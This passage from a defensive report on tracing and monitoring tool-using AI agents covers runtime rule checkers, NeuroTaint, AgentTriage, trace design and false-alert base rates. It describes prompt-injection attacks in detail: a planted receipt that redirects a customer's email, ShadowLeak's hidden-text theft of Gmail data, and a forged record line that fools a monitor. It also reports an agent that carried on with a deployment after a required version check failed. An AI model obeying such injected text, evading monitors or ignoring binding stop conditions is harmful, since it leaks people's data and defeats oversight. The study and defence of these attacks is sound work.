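The comparison somewhat favours VIGIL. The researchers kept a violating run only if its trace clearly showed the broken rule and the responsible events. Where a rule depended on history, they gave AgentSpec and Progent the closest approximation those systems could express. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL led its best rival by less than half a point on F1. This suggests that its advantage on the 152 runs came from checking history.

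The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use. Nearly half of the test runs broke a rule, far more than a company should expect. If only 1 run in 100 broke a rule, about nine in ten alerts would be false at the same error rates.

Two of the errors show where such monitors are weak. In one run, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check that the rule required in between. VIGIL missed the violation because the recorder logged only the call to the script. In another, a rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a harmless change to one appointment.

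The translation step may also be open to attack, because the model that translates the rules receives samples of text from the run, some of which an attacker could have written. VIGIL checks that each translated rule is well formed and uses terms from the run, but a rule can pass both checks and still have the wrong meaning. For a rule as important as the shop's mail rule, a person should write or review the formal version before the assistant runs. This would also save time, since VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average and the solver accounted for only 0.27 seconds of that.

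Li and colleagues also examined 216 runs with skills that companies had published, replacing outside programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one case, a skill from the data company Databricks told the agent to stop if its command-line program was missing or outdated. The version check did not return an acceptable result, but the agent continued with the deployment. The skill's developers had assumed that the agent would treat the instruction as binding.

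These results come from replayed or recorded runs, so they don't show how well agents recover when VIGIL blocks a live call.

### Safe decisions that combine into a violation

Coding agents often work on public projects without anyone watching. When a stranger files a bug report, the agent reads it and runs commands to investigate, and a later step posts the result. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds automated penetration testing tools, attacked three such agents in the vendors' own code repositories and default configurations. He presented the results at Black Hat in August 2026.

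Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that, in Anthropic's case, the program approved commands that only read data, and the workflow published their output. Reading a file is safe if the result stays private, but the workflow made it public. Publishing a result is safe if it contains no secrets, but the approved commands could read credentials. Together, the two decisions leaked those credentials.

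In OpenAI's Codex, an early stage could write to a file in a shared workspace. A later stage with more privileges loaded that file as trusted instructions, on the assumption that only the project's owners had written it. Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had configured.

The vendors responded in different ways:

- **Anthropic** released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. It also paid Meged bounties.
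- **Google** gave its flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a change to how unattended runs decide which folders to trust.
- **OpenAI** split its workflow into isolated jobs, as Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports. Underhill adds that it documented the instruction file as an untrusted input.

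Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws. Companies that copied the old workflows may still have the same weakness, because OpenAI separated the stages only in its own repository.

Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's workflow, each new one after the previous one had been patched. He argues that paying a bounty for each bug encourages a vendor to treat bugs as separate when they share a cause. Novee has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the patches and Google's advisory make the flaws themselves credible. Meged recommends checking trust again wherever a component uses a result, because a label such as "read-only" describes the command, not what happens to its output.

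The shop's mail rule does this for customer records. Once a coding agent has read a file that may contain credentials, a similar rule could block anything it produces from going to a public page.

### What human approval can catch

A person can judge things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether an employee meant to share one customer's details with another, but only from what the program displays. If the staff assistant asks for permission to email "C-2210", the employee probably won't notice that this is the wrong customer. The screen should show the recipient's name and address and the full text of the message.

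Approval must also apply to the exact call the program will execute. If the employee approves a summary and the model then writes the email, the employee hasn't approved any particular recipient or text. The program should store the complete call, show it to the employee, and execute that copy.

When an agent runs unattended, there can be nobody to approve what it does. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that earlier versions of Google's agent, when run in an automated pipeline, automatically trusted the folder they were working in, which can contain files from a stranger. Google's update requires someone to mark the folder as trusted first, as the interactive version already did, so some existing pipelines can't load their settings until their owners do this. If a call needs approval and nobody is available to give it, the safe default is to block the call.

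People tend to approve requests without reading them when the requests appear too often. The sequence rule can reduce the number of requests, because the staff assistant can email C-1041 about C-1041's own order without requesting approval. It needs approval only when the rule blocks an email, for example because C-1041 wants the delivery details sent to a partner who is also a customer. The request can then explain that the rule blocked the email because this session has read C-1041's record and the email is going to someone else.

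## Recording traces that show a crossing

A rule that applies to a sequence of calls, such as the staff assistant's mail rule, can fail when an event is missing from the record. After an incident, an investigator also can't base a conclusion on an event that nobody recorded.

To show a crossing, a trace needs to cover both sides of the boundary and the check between them:

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
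|---|---|
| Origin of each piece of context | Who wrote the text that asked for this action? |
| Model output before and after filtering | Did the model write something harmful, and did the filter catch it? |
| Tool name and arguments | What was the program about to do, and to whom? |
| Tool result | Did the action happen? |
| Identity whose authority the call used | Whose rights made the call possible? |
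| Policy decision, with the rule applied | Did a check run, and what did it compare? |
| Memory writes, with their origin | Whose text produced the note that a later session loaded? |
| Outbound requests | Which servers received data? |

Traces need separate fields for origin and authority. In the ServiceNow attack, an administrator's rights covered every step, so a log that recorded only identities would have looked normal.

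A tool call also needs two events in the trace, one for the attempt and one for the result, with a shared identifier. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tool that diagnoses security incidents from agents' traces, requires this identifier because the order of events isn't enough to match results to attempts. When an agent runs several calls at once, the result that follows an attempt in the log may belong to a different call.

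### Eight events at the support desk

Suppose an early version of the furniture shop's assistant let the model choose an email's recipient, and the mail tool checked only that the address was well formed. A customer uploads a receipt that someone else sent her. The developer assumed that a receipt could only supply facts about a purchase, but this one also contains an instruction and an outside email address, called A below.

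| # | Event | Origin or authority | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer message | Customer C-1041, signed in | Asks the assistant to check a receipt against her order and email her a summary |
| 2 | Attachment text enters the context | Uploaded file, author unknown | A receipt, an instruction about where to send summaries, and address A |
| 3 | Call k1, order lookup | Written by the model, run with C-1041's rights | Her order number |
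| 4 | Result of k1 | Order database | Date, price, status and tracking number |
| 5 | Call k2, send email | Written by the model, run with the shop's mail account | Recipient A; the body contains the data from event 4 |
| 6 | Policy decision on k2 | Mail tool | Allowed, because the address is well formed |
| 7 | Result of k2 | Mail service | Message delivered to A's mail server |
| 8 | Reply to the customer | Written by the model, then filtered | Before: confirms the email and links to A. After: confirms the email, with the link removed |

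The customer asked for an email to herself, but the program sent her order to someone else. Event 6 shows that the program didn't check the recipient against her account. Event 8 shows why she didn't notice. The filter correctly removed an unknown link, but this also removed the only sign on her screen that the email had gone elsewhere.

The trace can easily lose one field, the origin of event 2, if the program pastes the extracted text into the customer's message and logs the two as one. The trace then begins with a message from C-1041 asking for a summary to be sent to address A. Every later event fits that request, because she may read her own order and share it with anyone. The shop also treats text that customers paste as their own, so a reviewer who follows the map would close the case.

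Leaving the tool arguments out of the log hides the violation just as well. A log of only tool names would show an order lookup and then an email, which is what the customer asked for.

### What a trace can prove

The complete trace shows a breach of confidentiality, because the data went to an address that the customer never mentioned. It only suggests a breach of integrity. Address A appears in the attachment and then in the call, so the attachment very probably supplied it, but the trace doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently without the attachment.

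*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, sorts the links between events by how they are known. A program can log some links directly, such as which result a call produced. A person or a tool has to infer whether one step depended on another. The weakest links come from the agent's own statements, such as a citation or a stated reason.

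An inferred link remains an inference even with more detailed logging, so Wang and colleagues recommend that a team expecting audits log each step and spend the rest of its budget on the ability to replay runs and on a procedure for people to judge whether evidence supports a claim. They argue that recording every token would provide neither.

To replay the support desk run, a reviewer would restart it from event 3 without the attachment, using a mail tool that sends nothing. A model's output varies, so the reviewer needs several runs with the attachment and several without it. If the model writes to A in nine of ten runs with the attachment and in none of ten without it, the attachment almost certainly caused the email. The shop can do this only if it recorded the full context, the settings and the exact model version, and if the provider still offers that version.

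The survey has clear limits as a guide to the field. It started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, and no second person independently checked how each work was classified. Seventeen of the 71 works are preprints without peer review, and these cluster in the areas that matter most here, including observability and enforcing rules while an agent runs. The distinction between logged and inferred links doesn't depend on how complete the survey is.

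There is no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, partly because the missing events leave no record in it. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing a system's trace with an exhaustive one from a specially built reference program. The shop can do this on a small scale by carrying out a known series of actions in a test session and checking that each one appears in the log.

### Recomputing a diagnosis without a model

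AgentTriage offers another kind of replay, which repeats the analysis of a recorded run without rerunning the agent. An adapter for each agent framework converts its native records into 13 types of event, such as outside text arriving, a memory write or a guardrail's decision. Fixed code then picks one action to explain, follows the recorded links back to its source, and compares the action with a policy written before the run. Each claim in the result must cite the events that support it. If the required evidence is missing, the tool reports that the trace is insufficient. The analysis uses no language model, so the same trace, adapter version and policy always produce the same result.

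Ying and colleagues built adapters for five frameworks. Three supply an identifier for each tool call. For the other two, the adapter has to create one, so the link between an attempted call and its result is only as reliable as the adapter.

The diagnoses were tested on 120 runs. Two people labelled the runs without seeing the tool's answers, and a third settled disagreements. A diagnosis counted as correct only if the action, its status, its arguments, the policy outcome and the cited evidence were all correct.

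| Measure | AgentTriage | Strongest rival, a language model reading the same events |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct diagnoses | 85.8% | 68.3% |
| Required evidence supplied | 96.6% | 84.2% |

About 3.6% of AgentTriage's claims still lacked proper support. All the runs used synthetic files and harmless stand-ins for attacks, in scenarios the researchers designed, so accuracy on a company's own incidents may be lower.

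The method would establish from the eight events that the email went out, because k2 joins the attempt to the result. It would probably not establish that the attachment influenced the choice of recipient. Ying and colleagues accept that one field influenced another only if the framework reported the transfer, and matching text doesn't count. Here a model read the attachment and wrote the recipient, so no ordinary code copied the address, and the framework had no transfer to report. Tools such as NeuroTaint try to infer this kind of influence, but their answers are less certain.

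AgentTriage explains the latest completed action, which it chooses before consulting the policy. If the assistant had looked up a second order after sending the email, AgentTriage would have diagnosed that harmless lookup instead of the email. An investigator should therefore apply the method to every sink in the run.

### The state of the logging conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing a common format for generative AI, so that a team using several frameworks can log them all the same way. The format represents a run as a trace made of spans, each describing one timed operation, such as a model call.

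The format is still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), an article from the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. The old pages remain online, but according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, they are no longer maintained.

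According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 of the conventions added details of tool calls, version 1.39 added the tool-connection standard MCP, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, so a search written for the old name would miss newer records. A team using the conventions should pin the version and check its searches after each upgrade.

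Two gaps matter for security. First, capturing content is optional, and Wang describes it as something the operator has to turn on. An older document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that captures prompts to let operators turn capture off, partly for privacy. An operator who leaves it off may have a record of the eight events without the text that reveals the violation. Second, none of the changes that Greptime lists adds a field for who wrote a piece of context, so operators would have to add their own.

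### Where the trace stops

A program can record only what passes through it, and several routes for data lie outside.

In an attack like EchoLeak, the user's browser sends the request that carries the data out, so that request would not appear in the application's trace. The shop can record the filtered reply and every address in it that a browser might load. This record shows where data could have gone, but not whether the browser sent it.

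**The provider's servers** can also make requests that the customer never sees. In 2025 the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches many sources and writes a report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* explains that the attack required a user to connect the agent to Gmail and ask for sources from the web. An attacker emailed the user instructions in text too small or pale to notice. The agent read them and sent data from the inbox to the attacker.

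Radware's *ShadowLeak* emphasises that the data left from OpenAI's own cloud, so it could not be observed from the user's computer or an employer's network. Monitoring a company's outgoing traffic only catches data that crosses the company's network, and here the data was already outside it. According to SecurityBrief, the attack left no sign at the network level that anyone had read or sent the data. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

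The patch closed that flaw, but customers still can't see the requests an agent makes from someone else's servers. Only the provider can log them, so before connecting private data, a company should find out whether it can obtain records of the agent's tool calls and outbound addresses.

**Agents run by other companies** pose a similar problem. The shop's log contains the question the shop sent to a courier's agent and the answer that came back, but not what the agent read in between. The shop should record the answer's origin as "courier's agent, inputs unknown" and rate it like a web page. A shared request identifier would at least let the two companies match their logs later.

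Some providers withhold a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer, or return only a summary. This is a smaller loss than it seems because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the reasoning is itself model output. A model may cite a passage that it didn't use, or act on a memory that it never mentions. An investigator can use stated reasoning to decide what to replay, but shouldn't treat it as a record of why the model acted.

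**Memory** lasts beyond a single session, but most traces cover only one. The memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed all support writing and retrieving notes to some degree, but none fully supports checking a note against the evidence behind it. The tools that track influence work from outside the memory store, and their results don't persist after the session. The shop can store a note's origin and session identifier in the note itself. If the assistant merges two notes, the new note must keep both origins.

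### The log as a leak

The eight-event trace contains a customer's order, a stranger's email address and the full text of a private file. A complete set of such traces may be the most revealing data that the shop holds. Wang and colleagues warn that tracing can itself become a security risk, and call for measures such as collecting less, restricting access and limiting retention. Each makes an investigation harder:

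| Measure | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|
| Redaction | The value, and often the ability to tell two values apart |
| Hashing | Near matches, and anything that requires reading the text |
| Restricted access | Time, and help from staff who know the product but may not read the log |
| Short retention | Replay, and evidence about incidents that surface late |

Credentials are easy to remove from a trace, because an investigator needs to know which key a call used but not its value. Email addresses are harder. If the program replaces every address with the word "email", event 5 again looks like the summary that the customer requested. To avoid this, the program can check whether the recipient's address matches the one on her account and record the result before removing the address. This only preserves the results of checks that someone planned in advance.

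Hashing the address lets the investigator see that events 2 and 5 contain the same one without reading it. A hash function turns a value into a fixed-length code, and the same value always gives the same code. The program has to extract the address from the attachment and hash it separately, because the hash of a whole file can't be matched to the hash of an address inside it.

An ordinary hash does little to protect values that are easy to guess. The shop has only 10,000 possible customer numbers, so anyone who obtains the log could hash them all in under a second and look up the matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret and out of the log. Changing the key limits the damage from a leak, but it also stops the investigator from matching events logged before the change with those logged after it.

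Neither method works well for free text, since a name can appear anywhere in it. The shop can keep messages, attachments and replies in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, and delete them after, say, 30 days. The main trace would hold the identifiers, origins, decisions and keyed hashes for longer. After the text is deleted, an investigator can still follow the path from the attachment to the email but can no longer replay the run. A note in memory may outlast both stores, which is another reason to record its origin in the note itself.

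Deletion also makes it harder to prove that a log is genuine. Wang and colleagues found no system whose published description showed that its traces would reveal later tampering. An employee who could edit the shop's log could remove event 6 and claim that the mail tool had no chance to reject the request. If each event includes a hash of the one before it, the events form a chain, and removing one breaks it. The chain can cover a keyed hash of each text instead of the text itself, so that the shop can delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain. But someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain from the point of the change, so the shop has to regularly deposit the latest hash with somebody outside its control.

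## Detecting violations in recorded traces

Once the furniture shop logs its runs properly, it has far more traces than anyone can read, so a program has to select the ones a person should review. Four methods can do this, and each checks for something different. The table shows how they apply to the run in which text on a receipt caused a customer's order to be sent to address A.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the receipt run | What stays open |
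|---|---|---|---|
| Rule over the sequence of calls | Did the calls break a rule about their order or data? | Yes: the email went to an address that isn't on the customer's account | Why the model chose that address |
| Matching | Does text from a source reappear in a sink's arguments? | Yes: address A is in the attachment and in the call | Whether the model would have used A anyway |
| Counterfactual replay | Does the call still happen without the source? | Probably not | Whether the influence was legitimate |
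| Model as judge | Does the run look wrong? | Whatever the model concludes | Whether the model is right |

### Rules over recorded calls

A rule that can block a live call can also be used to search old traces. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) did this using runs already published with three benchmarks, without running any agents. AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection against agents that do banking, travel and office tasks, includes about 36,700 recorded runs. STAC contains 483 attacks made of calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe.

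One study used MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, to check recorded traces against five general rules written in temporal logic. Every rule requires approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or a setting.

| Recorded runs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
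| AgentDojo (GPT-4o only) | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | The collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo row covers 6,803 of the 36,700 runs, and only 123 of those 6,803 contain no attack, so the true false-alarm rate could be from about 22% to 38%. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo includes, detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false-alarm rates from 16.7% to 34.8%. The rules did badly on R-Judge because the harm there is often in what the agent wrote, such as unsafe advice, which a rule about the order of calls can't detect.

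Even the 70.1% figure overstates how well the rules detect attacks, because an AgentDojo run counts as detected if any rule fires anywhere in it, including on a payment the user asked for. The rules fire on 29% of runs with no attack, so some of the detections must be coincidental. The finding that a rule fired before the harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks may be inflated for the same reason.

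The recorded runs contain almost no approvals: none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six in the STAC chains and two in the R-Judge records, judging by the tools' names. A rule against taking risky actions without approval therefore flags almost any risky action. In AgentDojo's banking tasks it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs, because both attackers and customers want to move money. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

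Better logging alone would not have helped, because the recorded runs contain few or no user approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve its actions. In STAC, the user does come back, but only 0.6% of chains contain an approval before the harmful step. By comparison, τ-bench is a collection of customer-service conversations in which the agent's instructions require it to confirm changes with the customer, and 52.5% of its 1,980 runs contained permission before the change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate.

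None of the three attack collections records real times or the state of the system before and after a call. A rule that an approval expires after 24 hours can't run on them, so the researchers had to write their own logs to show that such rules work. They propose recording twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the state before, the state after, and the origin's trust level. The furniture shop's eight-event trace lacks several of these. For instance, if a manager approves a refund, the shop needs an identifier that connects the approval to one payment.

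Rules over traces also depend on sorting tool names into the right types. An early version of the study counted any tool whose name contained "ack" as an acknowledgement, which matched "Slack". As a result, 595 calls that added people to Slack or removed them counted as approvals, and each one kept later rules in the same run from raising alerts. After the correction, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. Errors that suppress alerts can go unnoticed for a long time because they leave no alert to investigate.

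### When the attacker writes the history

Checking where the payee came from makes the rule more precise. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no payment without approval" with "no payment to anyone who hasn't already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data". False alarms on ordinary banking runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients gave a smaller improvement.

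The monitor identified account data by its layout, so it treated any text formatted like a bank record as if it had come from the bank. The researchers added one line to each flagged trace, formatted as a record and naming the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted the payee in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged, and in 99% of the corresponding email runs. Because the runs were recordings, the added line affected only the monitor and not the agent's behaviour. The monitor therefore had the same flaw it was meant to detect, since it trusted text that it had not checked.

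The repaired rule accepts a payee as known only if a lookup made by the agent returned the name. All the tested tricks then failed, and the detection and false alarm counts stayed exactly the same. An attacker who controls the lookup service could still get through. On traces without an attacker, the weak and repaired rules give identical results, so a team that tests its monitor only on ordinary traffic can't tell which rule it has.

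### How NeuroTaint defines a flow

Someone has to think of each sequence rule in advance. Looking for any path from a source to a sink is more general. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for such paths in completed runs.

The formal model treats a run as a series of steps, each consisting of a tool, its arguments and its result. From this the paper builds three definitions:

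- A **source** is any tool whose return value may contain content that an attacker controls.
- A **sink** is any tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect.
- A **taint label** is a triple ⟨id, t, σ⟩ attached to a piece of data. The first two parts identify the source event that produced the data, and σ is a confidence between 0 and 1.

NeuroTaint's definitions of sources and sinks are narrower than those in a map of the application because they cover only tools. An attachment that the shop's code pastes into the context is not a source until someone registers the text extractor as a tool. The reply on the customer's screen is not a sink, although EchoLeak sent its data out by that route. A team that uses NeuroTaint has to transfer its whole map to the policy file.

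A flow from source step *i* to a later sink step *j* can take three forms. In explicit content propagation, part of the source's result appears in the sink's arguments, perhaps reworded. In implicit control influence, none of the result appears in the arguments, but replacing it with neutral text would change whether the agent calls the sink, or with what arguments. In asynchronous provenance reuse, the flow crosses from one session to another or passes through stored memory. A delayed flow is also either explicit or implicit, because the third class describes when the data travels and the first two describe how, although the paper calls the three classes orthogonal.

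Cai and colleagues illustrate each class with a test case. The one for the explicit class uses GPT-Researcher, an agent that reads web pages and writes reports. A page contained hidden instructions to put a patient's details into the final memo in different words, and the agent complied. The agent was designed on the assumption that a web page would supply only findings to report. The memo repeated no phrase from the page but had the same meaning.

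The paper's example of implicit control is an agent built with Microsoft's AutoGen that normally passes search results to a tool for running code. One result described sending everything to an outside server as a required step, and the agent instead called a tool that posts data to the web. This broke the assumption that a search result could inform the task without determining which tool the agent called. The example fits its class badly because, according to the paper, such attacks leave no data at the sink, yet the server's address appears in both the search result and the call. A clearer example would be a page that causes an agent to delete a file the page never names.

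The delayed case uses Mem0, a memory store for agents. In one session, the agent saved a document containing a confidential revenue forecast. Days later, a user asked for an operations report, and the agent included the forecast. The design relied on everything in memory being fit for any later report.

### The graph and the two analysers

NeuroTaint is built around a dynamic context provenance graph. Each node is a tool call, with its arguments, its taint labels and the session it belongs to. Each link has a label, a confidence and a record of the test that found the connection. When the agent writes text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the taint labels with it and restores them when a later session loads the text. Wang and colleagues found that tools of this sort lose their results when a session ends, but NeuroTaint saves its graph to disk.

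NeuroTaint starts its analysis when the agent calls a sink, so loading a tainted note doesn't raise an alert. It collects every source that the graph connects to that call, then runs two analysers in order.

The matching analyser looks for explicit content with four tests, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. It checks for a canary, a marker string that NeuroTaint appended to the source's text when it arrived.
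2. It measures how much wording the two texts share, as the length of their longest common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 is enough.
3. It turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares them. The usual threshold is 0.60 on a scale where 1 means the same, and 0.85 for text that came from memory or a document search.
4. It repeats the comparison for each passage of the source separately, because one planted sentence hardly affects the overall meaning of a long page.

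The canary has to be in place before the agent reads the page, so the shop can't add one to last month's traces.

If matching finds nothing, NeuroTaint runs its causal analyser. The analyser replaces the source's result with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing, and prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow and uses the model's stated confidence as σ. When several sources lead to the same call, the analyser tests them one at a time.

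### Asking a model is not the same as replaying the run

That last step resembles a counterfactual replay, except that the paper's prompt asks a model to predict what the agent would do instead of running the agent again and observing what it does. The prediction takes less compute, at 457 tokens on average, but it can be wrong about the agent in ways that a replay can't.

Replay results also vary by chance. Suppose the model emails address A in three of ten runs with the receipt and in none of ten without it. If the receipt made no difference, all three emails would still occur in the runs with the receipt about 10% of the time, which is too often to conclude that the receipt caused them. With 30 runs in each condition, a result of nine against none would arise by chance about once in a thousand. An attack that works only occasionally therefore takes many replays to confirm, and in each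 replay the tools must return the same responses as in the original run.

Removing one source at a time also fails when either of two sources would have been enough on its own. If the receipt and a note in memory both name address A, the email still goes to A when either one is removed, so neither appears to have affected the result. An investigator should also remove all the untrusted sources together before working out which of them mattered.

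A replay shows only what the source does in general. If nine of ten runs with the receipt send the email to A, the original run may still have been a mistake unrelated to the receipt, though this is unlikely.

### How well NeuroTaint did

Cai and colleagues found no benchmark that labels flows from source to sink, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks, and half of them contain a flow. The researchers ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and used the majority result. They compared the results with FIDES, which attaches labels to data and enforces rules on what labelled data may reach.

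| System | Flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of flows that the system finds. The audit added 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, all after the run had finished.

NeuroTaint found all the flows that copied wording directly. Of its 13 misses, seven came from the 42 cases in which the agent reworded the text several times, three from the 40 implicit cases and two from the 30 that crossed sessions or agents. It wrongly flagged all 14 clean scenarios in which the sink's text was on the same subject as the source but was not derived from it. On the other 186 clean scenarios, it raised two false alarms.

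NeuroTaint's lead over FIDES is less impressive than the table suggests. FIDES raised no alerts on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests a problem with the set-up. It is also designed to block flows as they happen, so it treats a path from source to sink as suspicious whether or not anything travelled along it. NeuroTaint has a large lead only on its developers' own test. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and part of ToolEmu, which other people built, though those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows and so don't refute the result.

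The labels raise a further doubt, although two of the researchers reviewed every scenario and followed good practice by fixing the labels before comparing the systems. A label records what the scenario should produce, so a scenario counted as containing a flow even if the agent ignored the planted text in a particular run. The effect shows up with stronger agents. Recall fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini. The paper attributes this largely to attacks that the model stopped before they reached a sink, but the figures don't distinguish those from flows that NeuroTaint missed.

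The paper gives too little attention to its use of a 0.95 similarity threshold for "safe-control policies", instead of the usual 0.60. If this means that the clean scenarios ran under a stricter threshold than the others, the reported false-alarm rate is too low, because auditors of real traffic don't know beforehand which runs are clean.

NeuroTaint also uses the agent's intermediate reasoning, which some providers withhold, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy the auditor loses without it.

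### A model as the judge

A language model can assess whether a whole trace looks wrong without needing rules or thresholds. Unlike the other methods, it can also consider whether the result was bad for anyone. On its own, though, a model judge found fewer violations than VIGIL and fully diagnosed fewer incidents than AgentTriage.

Cai and colleagues tested a second stage in which a language model reviewed only the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged and judged whether the action in each was unsafe enough to block. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 179 of the 187 real flows and dismissed all 16 false alarms. GPT-4.1 mini also dismissed the false alarms, but it dismissed 61 real flows as well.

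Narrowing the judge's task to one source, one sink and the evidence between them makes sense, but the test made the task easier still by giving the judge hints that an investigator at the shop would not have. Along with the trace, the judge received the scenario's identifier and flow family, which may have given away the answer. It also had instructions to count planted test markers as unsafe and to pass cases that merely shared a topic, which accounted for nearly all the false alarms.

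Brauchler's warning about watchdog models applies to the judge and to the model that NeuroTaint queries about counterfactuals, because both read the attacker's text. None of TaintBench's scenario families tests whether that text can manipulate them.

### When violations are rare

Half of the scenarios in TaintBench contain a flow, while perhaps one run in 1,000 in the shop's log contains a violation. A detector with the same error rates on both would therefore produce a larger share of false alerts on the shop's log.

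The calculation needs the false-positive rate, the share of clean runs that NeuroTaint flags. It follows from the published precision and recall and from the share of positive scenarios, which is one half:

false-positive rate = recall × (positive share ÷ negative share) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

= 0.935 × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × 0.079 ÷ 0.921 ≈ 0.080

NeuroTaint flagged 16 of 200 clean runs, or 8%. At the same rates, in 100,000 runs of which 100 contain a violation involving such a flow, it would find about 94 of the violations and also flag 7,992 of the 99,900 clean runs. Precision would fall from 92% to 1.2%, or one real violation in about 86 alerts. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 670 hours.

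The 8% figure depends on the mix of clean scenarios in the benchmark, so the table also shows the result without the 20 that Cai and colleagues designed to be hard. In those 20, either the topics overlap or a model could have produced the same text from general knowledge.

| Detector | Violations found | Clean runs flagged | Real violations among alerts, at 1 run in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint, all clean scenarios | 93.5% | 8.0% | 1 in 86 |
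| NeuroTaint, without the 20 hard ones | 93.5% | 0.6% | 1 in 7 |
| Five general sequence rules on AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% | 1 in 418 |

The application determines which NeuroTaint row is more realistic. A research agent that summarises web pages would resemble the hard scenarios because it routinely writes about the same subjects as its sources. NeuroTaint might do much better on an agent that looks up orders and sends short confirmations.

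For half the alerts to be real at this rate of violations, a detector that finds 93.5% of them must flag fewer than one clean run in 1,000. A benchmark with 200 clean scenarios is too small to show that. Even with a perfect score, like that of the second-stage judge, a detector's true false-alarm rate could still be 1.5%, and then only about one alert in 18 would be real. Showing that a detector is good enough takes more than 3,000 clean runs with no false alarms. Most companies already have that many ordinary runs in their logs, and someone could check a sample of the ones the detector flags.

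Choosing which runs to audit helps more than a better detector would. The shop could first select the runs that sent something to an address not on the customer's account. If one in 20 of those runs contained a violation, about 38% of NeuroTaint's alerts on them would be real, assuming its error rates stayed the same. However, this would miss any violations in the runs that weren't selected.

### How common injections are on the web

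The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and little evidence exists to check it against. The best public evidence concerns injections on web pages. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Google's analysts searched for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

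Many of the real ones were pranks or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number, mostly crude, aimed to steal data or delete files. This malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so we can't convert the increase into a rate. The archive also leaves out most social media.

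The security company Forcepoint reported similar findings that week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), one page Forcepoint found contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, meant for agents that can spend money.

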